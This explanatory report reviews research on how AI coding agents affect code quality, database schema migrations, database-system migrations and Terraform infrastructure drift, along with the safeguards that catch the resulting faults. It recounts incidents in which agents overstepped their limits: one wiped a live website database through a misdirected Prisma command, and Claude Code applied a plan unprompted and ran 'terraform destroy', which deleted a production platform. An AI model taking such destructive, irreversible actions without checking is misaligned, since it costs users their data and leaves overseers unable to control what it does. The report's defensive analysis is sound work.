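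This is the best evidence against a general decline, because the design is as strong as the Cursor study's and the authors had expected the opposite result. The result also differs from the MetaGPT experiment in the previous section, where smells rose almost in step with program size. However, the interval includes a moderate increase, and six months is a short time for architecture to change. The researchers also lost 29 of their original 180 projects, many because the analysis ran out of memory on the largest codebases, where architectural trouble may be most likely.

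A program can also be free of cycles and still depart from the design its team intended. Ghimire and Damian tested this more directly by checking 7,480 commits against the dependency rules in projects' own context files. They found that 0.29 percent of agent-assisted commits broke a rule, compared with 0.16 percent of other commits. There were only 14 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

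### Agents' pull requests and people's

Most direct comparisons between agents and people draw on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. It also includes the reviews and detailed changes for 33,596 of these pull requests, all in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks).

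*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) uses this dataset and further GitHub records to compare how often agents and people introduce bugs. It matches 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same Python projects and the same periods, and divides the time each project had used agents into quarters. In every quarter, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, where it was very small.

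To find the bugs, the researchers searched for commits with words like "bug" or "fix" in their messages, then traced the repaired lines back to the commit that had last changed them. This method makes many mistakes. If a developer corrects the lamp shop's price formula, the method may flag a commit that only renamed a variable on the same line. In an earlier test of the same software, only 39 percent of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of those that had. These errors affect the results for both agents and people, so they are more likely to hide a difference than to create one. The study is good evidence against a large gap between the two, but it could have missed a moderate one.

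Both groups of changes had also passed review, and reviewers were stricter with the agents, merging about 77 percent of their pull requests in these projects and about 85 percent of people's. Merged changes are the right ones to examine in a study of drift, since rejected changes never reach the codebase. But the result then describes agents together with their reviewers, and a team that merged everything might see a different one.

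*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that agents differed more from each other than from people. Developers reverted 11.5 percent of people's changes, 6.1 percent of Codex's and 14.5 percent of Devin's. The rates for the other three agents were between 10.5 and 12.5 percent, too close to the human rate to distinguish. Suspicious security patterns appeared in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's.

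These figures are indirect. Kraishan looked for revert-style messages in later commits to the file each pull request had changed most, so some of those commits may have undone other changes. Most of the agents' pull requests also came from projects that contributed no human ones. By contrast, according to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, a study of about 110,000 pull requests by Popescu and colleagues found that agents' code was less likely than human code to survive and more likely to need later changes.

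### Why the findings differ

Some of these results seem to conflict only because the researchers measured different things. He and colleagues measured warnings and how hard code is to follow, Larsen and Moghaddam measured links between parts of a program, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues measured bugs that someone had noticed and fixed. A program's functions can become more convoluted while the links between its modules stay the same. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, but they did not test this. For example, the copied price calculation at the lamp shop would not create a cycle, and it would not cause a bug until the sales tax changed.

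The studies also measured growth differently. Larsen and Moghaddam argue that code in the Cursor projects got worse per line, since warnings grew by 30 percent and lines of code by 28.6 percent. But the 28.6 percent is the increase in lines added each month, not in the size of the codebase, so it can't be compared with the growth in warnings in this way.

The programming language also matters. Undefined variables and similar references made up more than four fifths of the errors that Liu and colleagues found, and nearly all of them were in Python. A Java compiler rejects code that uses an undefined variable, so this kind of error would rarely reach a merged Java program.

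The projects were also very different. Half of the Cursor adopters had three contributors or fewer, and half were less than about a year and a half old when the researchers collected the data. The Java projects were more than six years old on average. Chapados and colleagues saw hardly any erosion in established projects over one release. The field results would fit that finding if the decline happens in young projects, which have little existing structure to follow. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is true, results from mature projects will miss much of the problem, because agents are more common in new ones. According to *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), leading organisations on GitHub used agents in about 15 percent of their older projects and 60 percent of their newer ones.

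Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent. In the Python projects, agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies and tests. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that people's tended to touch more files and delete more code. The pull requests in the bug comparison were closer in size but were not matched by type of task. This could skew the comparison, because an agent that mostly updates documentation should cause few bugs.

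Studies can also miss AI use that leaves no trace. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects use agents, concludes that relying on visible traces probably underestimates that use. If "human" pull requests contain AI-written code, or if comparison projects use a chatbot on the side, the two groups become more alike and the measured difference is smaller than the real one. Larsen and Moghaddam found traces of AI in 8 of their 90 original comparison projects, and others may have used AI without leaving visible traces. A finding of no difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the increases in the Cursor study may be underestimates.

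Finally, the tools have changed, and none of these studies covers the models of late 2026. Many of the projects had adopted Cursor before it made its agent mode the default in February 2025. The agents' pull requests in Kraishan's study end in July 2025, and Liu and colleagues' data end in March 2026.

### Which claims about accumulation hold up

The best-supported claim is that open-source projects that adopted Cursor ended up with more total warnings and complexity than similar projects, and that the excess outlasted the gain in speed. This matters even if the average line is no worse, because someone has to understand and maintain all of the code. There is much less evidence that code also gets worse line for line. That evidence is mainly the 9 percent increase in complexity, which was seen with one kind of tool from 2024 and 2025.

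Unresolved flaws from AI-authored commits are also accumulating. Liu and colleagues counted more than 100,000 by February 2026, up from a few hundred in early 2025. But the total would grow as AI-authored commits became more numerous, even if the number of flaws per commit stayed the same. More than half of the issues they tracked were less than three months old.

None of these studies tests the stronger claim that the debt compounds, with old flaws leading agents to write new ones. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same code through many changes and check whether the parts that started out worse also deteriorate faster. The closest evidence is the slowdown that He and colleagues found after complexity rose, but that concerns the amount of new code, not its quality.

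There is almost no field data on drift away from a team's intended design. Most researchers count warnings and smells because they can do so without knowing what the team intended. Only Ghimire and Damian compared agents' commits with written design rules, and they found 14 broken rules, which is too few to settle the question.

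## How do AI-made schema changes break things unnoticed, and what catches them?

Few teams write down a program's intended design in a form that a machine can check. A schema is an exception because the database enforces it. For example, the database rejects a word sent to a numeric column, whichever program sends it. But it enforces only what someone declared, and it usually holds no record of which programs rely on a column or what unit its numbers are in. Agents already create 60 percent of the new databases at Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting service, according to Knight (2026) in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*.

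### Five ways a migration can go wrong

The lamp shop's owner wants to rename the "total" column in the orders table to "amount_paid", because customers with discount codes no longer pay the total. An agent edits the schema file and uses a tool to generate the migration. Many such tools compare the old schema with the new one, and a rename looks the same to them as removing one column and creating another. If the migration does that, it deletes every past amount, but the new column has the right name and type, so tests that start from an empty database still pass.

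Removing a database column can cause errors even when the new version of a program doesn't need it. During a staged rollout, copies of the old version are still running, and each one that queries the column gets an error. The same happens if the team later rolls back to the old version. A program in another repository that uses the column, such as one that produces a quarterly report, may not fail for weeks.

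A migration can also tighten a constraint, for example by requiring an email address on every order. If 300 customers ordered by phone without giving one, PostgreSQL returns an error and doesn't apply the change. An agent might get past the error by filling the gaps with an invented address. If every existing order has an address, the change succeeds, but the database then rejects orders from any old copy of the program that leaves the address out.

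Some migrations are correct but slow. To change a column's type, PostgreSQL usually has to rewrite the whole table, and it blocks all other reads and writes on that table until it finishes. This takes milliseconds with fifty test orders but may take many minutes with fifty million orders, and nobody can check out during that time. Even a quick change can delay other queries if it has to wait for a long-running report, because later queries on the table then queue behind it.

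Finally, a column's meaning can change while its name and type stay the same. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (Montana, Marc and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with data on the Titanic's passengers. Two tables each have a ticket-class column, but one leaves out third class. An analysis that uses the wrong table can look correct but omit third-class passengers.

### Which check catches what

A migration linter checks the migration script without running it. For example, Squawk, an open-source linter for PostgreSQL, warns about dropped columns and changes that lock a table. A trial run applies the migration to a copy of the production data. A compatibility test runs the previous version of the program on the new schema. A consumer contract records what another program relies on, so that a build-time check can compare each change with it. Checks on data values measure the contents of the tables,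 such as the share of empty cells or the average amount.

| Fault | Linter | Trial run on a copy | Previous version on new schema | Consumer contract | Data values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename done as drop-and-create | Yes, flags the drop | Only if someone compares the data | Finds the missing name, not the lost data | Finds the missing name, not the lost data | Yes, the new column is empty |
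| Column removed while in use | Flags the drop, but not who reads the column | No | Yes, for that program | Yes, for programs with a contract | No |
| Constraint tightened | Often warns | Yes, for existing rows | Yes, if the old version writes rows that break it | Rarely | Yes, by counting offending rows first |
| Long lock | Yes, for known patterns | Only if the copy is full-size and someone times the run | No | No | No |
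| Changed meaning | No | Only if someone compares totals | Only if a test checks an amount | Only if it covers values or units | Yes, if the limits are tight enough |

A linter is quick and easy to run, but it checks only the script, so it can't account for the table's size. A trial run uses real rows, but a migration can finish without errors and still leave a column empty. Prisma, which makes a database tool, plans a service that will copy a customer's production database, apply the migration there and report any failure. The service would also have to compare the data and run the old program to justify the promise on Prisma's blog that customers will know "with certainty whether a migration is safe to deploy" (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*).

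Prisma 8, the current version, labels each step of a migration "additive", "widening", "data" or "destructive", so a gate can block any step that would destroy data. It also tests the database before and after each step. In Madden's example, which adds a phone number column, the tests check that the column is missing beforehand and present afterwards. Tests like these would also pass for the lamp shop's "amount_paid" column, even though it is empty.

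Consumer contracts protect only the consumers that someone has listed. Pact, a common tool for these contracts, records the requests that one program sends to another. The lamp shop's refund program reads the orders table directly, so Pact would have nothing to record.

### Renaming a column during a rollout

The safe way to rename "total" is to add before removing anything, which engineers call expand-then-contract.

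| Step | Change | Program reads | Program writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an "amount_paid" column that may be empty | total | total |
| 2 | Release a version that fills both columns | total | both |
| 3 | Copy the old amounts into "amount_paid" | total | both |
| 4 | Release a version that reads the new column | amount_paid | both |
| 5 | Release a version that ignores the old column | amount_paid | amount_paid |
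| 6 | Drop "total" | amount_paid | amount_paid |

The team should finish the rollout in step 2 before it starts copying the amounts. Suppose it copies them at noon, while one machine still runs the version from step 1. At 12:05 that machine takes an order for 36 euros and fills in only "total". After step 4, the shop's program finds no payment for that order. The team should also count the rows in which the two columns differ before it switches reads. If the database requires a value in "total", the team has to relax that rule before step 5. Copying in small batches avoids a long lock.

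The team can undo the latest release at any step up to the fifth, because the old and new versions of the program can share the database, but it can't simply undo the sixth. Before step 5, while the shop's program still fills "total", the team could suspend every program's permission to read that column for a week. If a forgotten program then fails, restoring the permission fixes it at once.

This takes three releases instead of one SQL command. An agent told to rename a column has little reason to choose the longer route if the tests pass either way, so the team should require it. The team also has to finish every step, because stopping after step 2 leaves two columns that are supposed to match, and the next agent may update only one of them.

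### From dollars to cents

The shop's American site records payments in dollars, in a decimal column called "amount". Its payment provider works in cents, so an agent changes the checkout program to store cents and multiplies the existing amounts by 100. Both edits are correct, but a monthly sales report in another repository still treats the column as dollars. For 100 orders of $36 each, the report now shows $360,000 instead of $3,600, without raising an error.

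It would be worse if the agent forgot to convert the old rows. With 50 orders from before the change and 50 after it, the report would show 50 × 36 + 50 × 3,600 = $181,800. Dividing that total by 100 wouldn't correct it. You couldn't tell from the amounts alone which rows to repair, since 3,600 could be one lamp in cents or a hotel's order for a hundred lamps in dollars.

A data contract, a machine-readable description of what a table should contain, might help. Montana and colleagues describe the contracts in Bauplan, the data platform they work on, where mismatched schemas have been a recurring cause of failure across millions of jobs. Bauplan checks contracts while a developer writes Python code, when it plans a run, and again on the actual data before it saves any results. If a column that should hold decimals arrives with whole numbers, Bauplan can report an error. That might happen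 to catch a switch to cents if the agent also changed the column to whole numbers. But in the contract for the Titanic fares, the unit appears only in a note, "Ticket cost (British pounds)", which a person or an agent may read but the type check doesn't use.

SLayer's *Schema drift* documentation describes a looser check. SLayer is a query tool that keeps its own models of database tables and compares them with the live schema. It finds dropped columns and traces the calculations, filters and joins that depend on them. But it sorts column types into only four broad groups. Whole numbers and decimals both count as "number", so it wouldn't report a change from one to the other.

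Checks on values have the best chance of catching these errors, but only with the right limits. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a system that warns when a table loses 30 percent of its rows or when the share of empty values rises by 20 percentage points. The second warning would catch the botched rename, but the paper lists no alert for the switch to cents, which removes no rows and adds no empty values. The system's contracts can also set a permitted range. A limit of $500 per order would stop a $36 lamp recorded as 3,600, but not a $3 bulb recorded as 300. Comparing this week's median payment with last week's would be more reliable, because a hundredfold jump is hard to miss. An AI also writes the contracts in this system, so a misunderstanding about units could end up in both the code and the check.

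The shop could avoid the problem by adding a column called "amount_cents" and following the same six steps. The report would keep getting amounts in dollars as long as the checkout program filled both columns. If the team withdrew permission to read the old column before the program stopped filling it, the report would fail with an error instead of silently leaving out new orders.

### Rules that the schema leaves out

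Many rules about data exist only in the program that normally writes it, so an agent that writes directly to the database bypasses them. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested this with a database of students, instructors and course content. They chose six rules that the schema didn't declare, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. Five times per rule, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write SQL for changes that the rule should govern.

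When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers checked anything, though a human programmer given the same request might not have checked either. In another 60 attempts, the prompt listed all six rules. Forty of those answers made the change only if it was allowed, but otherwise did nothing and raised no error, so a blocked change might look successful to the caller. Fifteen raised an error, four had no check, and one was empty.

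Many of the checks could also fail when two programs act at once. If an instructor has four advisees and two programs both count four, each may add one, making six. Only one of the 60 answers used PostgreSQL's general protection against this. Another locked seven of the database's eight tables to add a single row. Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL but didn't run it, and they are promoting their own extension for enforcing such rules. Still, the results are a good reason to declare a rule in the database where possible, because a declared rule applies to every program.

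A rule can't always be declared in the database. The SQL standard has included a command for rules that span several tables since 1992, but Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major database system, Oracle 26ai, that supports it, and only in a limited way. They suggest first trying a new rule on live traffic without blocking anything, which would also reveal programs that violate a tightened constraint.

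### Queries that a model writes on the spot

Some companies let staff ask questions in English and have a language model translate them into SQL. These queries depend on the schema too, but nobody can find them by searching the code, because they don't exist until someone asks a question.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoSchema*, tested how such models cope with changed schemas. They kept the questions fixed and altered the databases in ten ways, by adding, removing, renaming, splitting or merging columns or tables. The models always received the new schema. Here are the percentages of queries that returned the right result for GPT-4 and for two versions of Code Llama, one trained only on the original schemas and one also trained on altered ones:

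| Schema | Code Llama, original training | Code Llama, varied training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 | 57 | 47 |
| Columns renamed | 54 | 52 | 45 |
| Tables added | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| Tables split | 38 | 46 | 47 |
| Tables merged | 43 | 45 | 45 |

Changes to tables hurt performance the most, mainly for the model trained only on the original schemas. It had learned to combine every table in the prompt, so adding even an irrelevant table caused errors. GPT-4's scores barely changed. The rows don't contain exactly the same questions, so small differences mean little. The researchers also removed tables or columns that a question needed and trained a model to decline in such cases, but it still wrote a query about 16 percent of the time.

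These models are several generations old, but newer ones have a related problem. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) stored the same social media data in ten equivalent schemas and had models answer the same 15 questions using each one. Gemini 3's answers matched between two schemas 82 percent of the time on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 68 percent and ChatGPT 5's 44 percent. On a retail database, with clearer questions and some newer models, the figures were 89 percent for Gemini, 82 percent for Claude and 69 percent for GPT-5.4.

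Some of the wrong answers looked plausible. In one schema, a query about all creators used the table of streamers, who are only one kind of creator, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843. A team that merges two tables could change the figures in its staff's reports without triggering an error message. To catch this, it could save a set of questions with known answers and ask them again on a trial copy of the database after each migration.

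The study probably overstates the effect of the schema, because the researchers asked each question only once per schema, and a model may answer differently a second time even if nothing has changed. DeepSeek, for example, got a question right in one schema and wrong in another where the relevant tables had the same structure.

### Agents that move a database from Oracle to PostgreSQL

Moving to another database system is a much larger schema change, and the same type name may mean different things in the two systems. Oracle's DATE type includes the time of day and PostgreSQL's doesn't, so an agent that copies the type name loses the time from each value.

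In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026) had a system describe 1,006 Oracle files in a specification and then generate PostgreSQL code from it. The system produced code for 623 files, and 380 of the results ran. The specifications didn't always work for other agents. When Google's Gemini received one written by Amazon's Kiro, only 2.3 percent of Gemini's output was valid SQL, and a second run did similarly badly.

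Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, tested whether an agent gets better at converting Oracle code to PostgreSQL as it remembers past conversions. Every version of the agent scored lower than a trivial program that found the most similar Oracle example in the training data and copied the PostgreSQL code paired with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the program scored 0.222, while the best version of the agent, which ran on Qwen3-Coder, scored 0.163.

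The result reflects the design of the test more than the abilities of language models. For 72 percent of the test items, the expected answer also appeared in the training data, so copying often returned it. When the researchers divided the data again without this overlap, the score for copying fell to 0.119, and the versions they reran scored between 0.149 and 0.178. Memory then made no detectable difference. The scores also measured similarity to a PostgreSQL documentation example on the same topic, not whether the conversion worked. Other tests in this field have had similar flaws. In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026), the names of the original records revealed the right answers.

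The same team ran a different agent's conversions of real code and compared the results with Oracle's behaviour. An empty script matched Oracle on 11 of 20 pieces of code, because Oracle raised no error on those 11 and an empty script never raises one. The agent matched Oracle on one. Matching Oracle was therefore weak evidence that a conversion was correct. PostgreSQL's acceptance of the code was weak evidence too, because PostgreSQL can store a procedure without checking that the tables it mentions exist. Of the conversions PostgreSQL accepted, 10 percent were wrong in one round and 22 percent in a later one. Over about four weeks of human-supervised corrections, the number of demonstrably correct conversions rose from 98 of 216 to 167 of 224, largely because the team repaired its own testing software.

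A team planning such a move should therefore run the old and new databases on the same inputs and compare the results. Some newer systems include stricter checks. The agent in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) installs its output in a trial PostgreSQL database and reports what it could not verify. In *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026), the language model proposes conversions, but ordinary code runs the pass/fail checks on them.

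### The wrong database

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live Supabase database of a personal website. The developer wrote on Reddit that the agent wiped the database within ten minutes, and that weaker models had never done so on the same project (quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, 2026).

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news article based on the post, that the agent was reworking some of the site's pages and had permission to fix the schema itself. It ran "prisma migrate diff", a command that compares schemas. For this comparison, Prisma needed a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved migrations. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma emptied that.

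All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated saved migrations didn't include them. This drift made the damage slightly worse, but the rows would have been lost anyway. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Backups and other sources later supplied most of the lost content.

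A linter could not have prevented this, because the error was in the database address, not in a migration script. Giving the agent a separate test database and no access to the production password would have prevented it. Madden blames tools more than agents, and admits that older versions of Prisma suggested wiping the database when they couldn't reconcile it. Prisma 8 has no shadow database, because it plans migrations by comparing two versions of the schema offline. It also marks each database with its current schema version and rejects any migration that starts from a different one. But as Madden concedes, no tool can stop an agent with the production password from connecting directly and running any command.

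## How does infrastructure come apart from its written description, and can checks or agents put it right?

The agent that emptied a live database had given Prisma one wrong address. Terraform, HashiCorp's infrastructure tool, depends on a file of such addresses, and an error in that file can affect every server and database a company runs.

### Files, state file and running resources

Suppose the lamp shop rents a web server and a database from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. The shop's declared files describe the resources that should exist. A separate state file lists which real resource running on AWS belongs to each entry in the declared files. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the entry "aws_instance.foo" stands for a server with the identifier i-abcd1234.

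Early prototypes of Terraform used tags, which are labels that a customer attaches to a resource, instead of a state file. But some resources don't support tags, and the cloud provider can't easily supply the missing information. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that the cloud has no central record of a customer's infrastructure. A program has to query each resource separately, and it must know that a server exists before it can query it.

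The state file also records which resources depend on which, so Terraform can delete them in the right order even after someone has removed them from the configuration files. By default, Terraform stores the state file on the user's computer, in the folder where it was run. HashiCorp recommends that teams keep it in shared remote storage, with a lock that stops two people from running Terraform at once.

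### How Terraform computes a plan

To produce a plan, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first looks up the existing resources it tracks and updates its record of them. It then compares the declared files with that record, and proposes whatever would make the real resources match the files. Here is what it would propose for the shop's database in different situations:

| In the declared files? | In the state file? | Running at AWS? | Proposal |
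|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, as declared | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, but someone changed a setting by hand | Change the setting back |
| Yes | Yes | No | Create a new, empty database |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delete the database |
| Yes | No | Yes | Create a second database |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing |

When the files are out of date, Terraform undoes a change that somebody needed, such as opening the port for the payment provider in December. If AWS can't change the setting in place, Terraform replaces the whole resource.

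When the state file is wrong, the plan can be wrong even though the files and the real resources agree. A missing entry leads to a duplicate resource, and an extra entry, perhaps from another project's state file, leads to a deletion. In the last row, nothing happens, so a server that somebody created on the AWS website can run for years, and cost money, without appearing in a plan.

Large companies sometimes skip the lookup in the first step because checking thousands of resources is slow. Terraform then relies on the values saved in the state file, and HashiCorp warns that the plan may be incomplete or incorrect. Wrong credentials can also corrupt the state file. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* describes a deprecated command that updates the file without asking for confirmation. With the wrong credentials, the command may find none of the resources and remove them all from the file.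 The resources would still be running, but the next plan would propose creating them again.

If a manual change was right, an engineer can use a "refresh-only" plan to update the state file without changing the real resources. The engineer also needs to edit the declared files, or the next ordinary plan may propose to undo the change.

### How Alexey Grigorev lost a production platform

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev ran Terraform with an empty state file, and about an hour later with one that listed too many resources. He teaches Terraform and founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data engineering and machine learning. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

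He wanted to move a second website to AWS. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised him to set up a separate Terraform project for the site. He told the agent to use the course platform's project instead, so that both sites could share a private network. This would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m., the agent ran a plan. Grigorev expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. He had recently changed computers, and the state file, which he thought was in remote storage, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build the whole platform again. The agent was running in a mode that doesn't ask for permission, so it had begun to apply the plan while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicate resources.

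Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, show him a list, and delete only those. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to his new computer. He told the agent about the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the one for the real platform.

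The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates one at a time. It said it would use "terraform destroy" instead, because removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That command deletes everything Terraform is tracking, which an hour earlier would have been only the duplicates. Grigorev thought the idea was reasonable and let it run.

The command deleted the course platform's database, network, load balancers and servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He wasn't alarmed at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m., but the backups were gone too. AWS warns users of *DeleteDBInstance* that deleting a database also deletes its automated backups, though not snapshots the customer took by hand.

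That page also says nobody can recover the automated backups, but AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says recovery through the support team may be possible for up to six days. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10 percent to his AWS bill. Support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

### Where a safeguard would have stopped it

| Safeguard | Effect that evening |
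|---|---|
| Separate Terraform project for the new site | The old state file would not have mattered, and the first plan would have been short |
| State file in remote storage | The first plan would have listed five or six resources |
| Approval before each change | Grigorev could have rejected the first plan before it created any duplicates |
| Reading the list of deletions | The real database would have been on the list before the destroy command ran |
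| Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting | Terraform would have rejected the destroy command, if the files in the folder still declared the database with this setting |
| AWS deletion protection | AWS would have refused to delete the database |
| No production credentials for the agent | The agent could not have reached the platform at any step |
| Backup independent of the database | The deletion would still have happened, but he could have restored the data himself |

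Deletion protection is a setting on the database at AWS, so it works even if the plan or the state file is wrong. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) says that it applies to deletions made through the website, the command-line tool and the programming interface that other software uses. It wouldn't have protected the load balancers, so the site might still have gone down, but Grigorev could have rebuilt those from the declared files. As he notes, anyone with sufficient permissions can switch the protection off, so it mainly prevents accidents.

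He turned on both kinds of protection and moved the state file to remote storage. He also set up backups that don't depend on Terraform or the database. Every night at about 3 a.m., a program builds a new database from the latest automated backup and runs a simple query on it. This tests whether the backup works and leaves him a spare copy. He wrote in his post that agents would no longer run Terraform commands and he would review each plan and carry out any deletion himself.

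The new website now has its own Terraform project but shares an AWS account with the course platform. Grigorev says he would use separate accounts for testing and production if he had a larger team, but considers this too much work for one person. The strongest safeguard in the table is therefore still missing.

"This incident was my fault", Grigorev wrote, explaining that he had relied too much on the agent and on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them. He had also overruled the agent's advice at the start. In the interview, he added that he wouldn't have made the mistake by hand, because he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run the destroy command. The mistake depended on the two of them sharing the work, because Grigorev knew what was in the archive but not where it had gone, while the agent had put it there but ran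 the command without checking what it would now delete. Several of the safeguards remove that risk for the next person who shares a task with an agent, which taking responsibility does not do.

### A policy check on the plan

Grigorev now relies on reading each plan himself, but a program can also read it, because Terraform can save a plan as JSON, a structured format. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes the plan's list of "resource changes", which gives the planned action for each resource. A replacement is listed as both a "delete" and a "create", so a rule that checks for "delete" will also find replacements.

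Rules that a program can apply in this way are called policy as code. Open Policy Agent is a widely used tool for them, and its *Terraform* tutorial shows how to give each plan a risk score. Deleting a group of automatically scaled servers adds 100 points, creating one adds 10 and changing one adds 1. For a single server, the figures are 10, 1 and 1. The policy approves a plan automatically if the total is below 30 and the plan doesn't change access permissions.

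The tutorial's first plan creates one group and one server, for a score of 10 + 1 = 11, so it passes. The second creates three groups and one server, for a score of 3 × 10 + 1 = 31, so it fails.

This is only a teaching example, and copying it unchanged would be dangerous. It gives no weight to databases, so a plan that only deleted the lamp shop's database would score 0 and pass. The rule on access permissions would also never find a match, because it looks for a resource type called exactly "aws_iam", while the real types have longer names, such as "aws_iam_role".

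Two simpler rules would suit the lamp shop better:

1. Reject the plan if it deletes any database.
2. Reject the plan if it creates more than twice as many resources as the request implies.

Whoever makes the request should supply the expected number, since an agent that misunderstands the task may also misjudge its size. Grigorev expected five or six resources, so the limit would have been 12 at most. The second rule would therefore have rejected the plan for a hundred, and the first rule would have rejected the destroy command issued an hour later. A team that wants to delete a database can ask a person to override the rule.

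The program should also check the same plan that Terraform later carries out. If someone creates a plan, checks it and then uses the ordinary "apply" command, Terraform computes a new plan, which may differ if anything has changed in the meantime. Saving the plan to a file and applying that file avoids this. The check is also no use if an agent can bypass it. Grigorev's agent had been deleting duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, which doesn't produce a Terraform plan.

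### A rename that deletes a database

Suppose the shop's files call the database "db", and the owner asks an agent to use clearer names. The agent changes "db" to "orders" and updates every reference. The pull request changes a few words, the files are valid, and the program's tests pass because they don't touch AWS.

But as HashiCorp's *Refactoring* explains, Terraform matches the state file to the declared files by the address of each entry, which includes its name. The state file has a database at the address "aws_db_instance.db", and the files no longer do. The files have one at "aws_db_instance.orders", and the state file doesn't. The plan is therefore:

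| Address | Action |
|---|---|
| aws_db_instance.db | delete |
| aws_db_instance.orders | create |

The new database would have the right name and settings but contain no orders. The renamed column in the previous section had the same problem.

To avoid it, the agent should add a "moved" block, which tells Terraform that the two addresses refer to the same resource:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.db
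  to   = aws_db_instance.orders
}
```

Terraform then updates only the address in its records and leaves the database alone. HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* strongly recommends keeping these blocks in shared code permanently. If the shop has a second copy of its infrastructure that nobody has updated since the rename, and an agent removes the block as clutter, the next plan for that copy will delete its database.

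Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting doesn't help here because it's part of the database's entry in the files, and after the rename there is no entry at the old address. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* confirms that Terraform will destroy a resource if someone removes its entry, even if the entry had this setting. In the forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a user named nurhun asked how to protect a resource from deletion by any means, and the reply was that the only sure way is a policy in an external system. AWS deletion protection is one such policy.

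The lamp shop's first rule would catch the rename because it covers every database. A rule that protected a list of names might miss it, because an agent asked to rename the database everywhere could also change "db" to "orders" in that list. The rule would then allow "db" to be deleted.

### What the check cannot see

A policy check relies on the plan being accurate, but a false state file can produce a plan that looks harmless. Suppose the lamp shop has four resources, loses its state file and asks an agent to add four more. The plan creates eight resources and deletes none. Both rules allow it, because eight is exactly twice the expected number. The shop ends up with a second, empty database, and the new web server may save orders there if customers reach it.

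The problem with Grigorev's first plan was obvious only because his platform was large. The plan contained no deletions, so a team that checked only for deletions would have approved it.

A state file can also link an entry to the wrong resource. When a team starts using Terraform for existing infrastructure, someone has to "import" each resource by matching it with an entry in the files. If an engineer matches the production database to the entry "test_db", a later plan to delete "test_db" will delete the production database. A rule against deleting any database would stop this, but one that exempts test databases wouldn't.

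To catch a false state file, the team needs information from outside the plan. The simplest test is to count the entries in the state file and compare the total with the last successful run. For Grigorev, the count would have dropped to zero when he changed computers, then jumped when the agent unpacked the archive. A program could also get a list of running databases from AWS and stop if any are missing from the state file.

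According to Open Policy Agent, the plan also lacks values that don't exist until Terraform applies it, such as the identifier AWS will give a new server. Even a plan that matches the request exactly can contain a setting that causes an outage, a problem covered in a later section.

### Finding drift with agents

Teams can detect some drift without AI by running a Terraform plan every night without applying it. Terraform can return a special exit code if the plan contains any changes. This check covers only the resources in the state file. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, which is mainly about the settings of agents themselves, recommends regularly comparing snapshots of the testing and production environments. These comparisons can reveal differences that built up over months.

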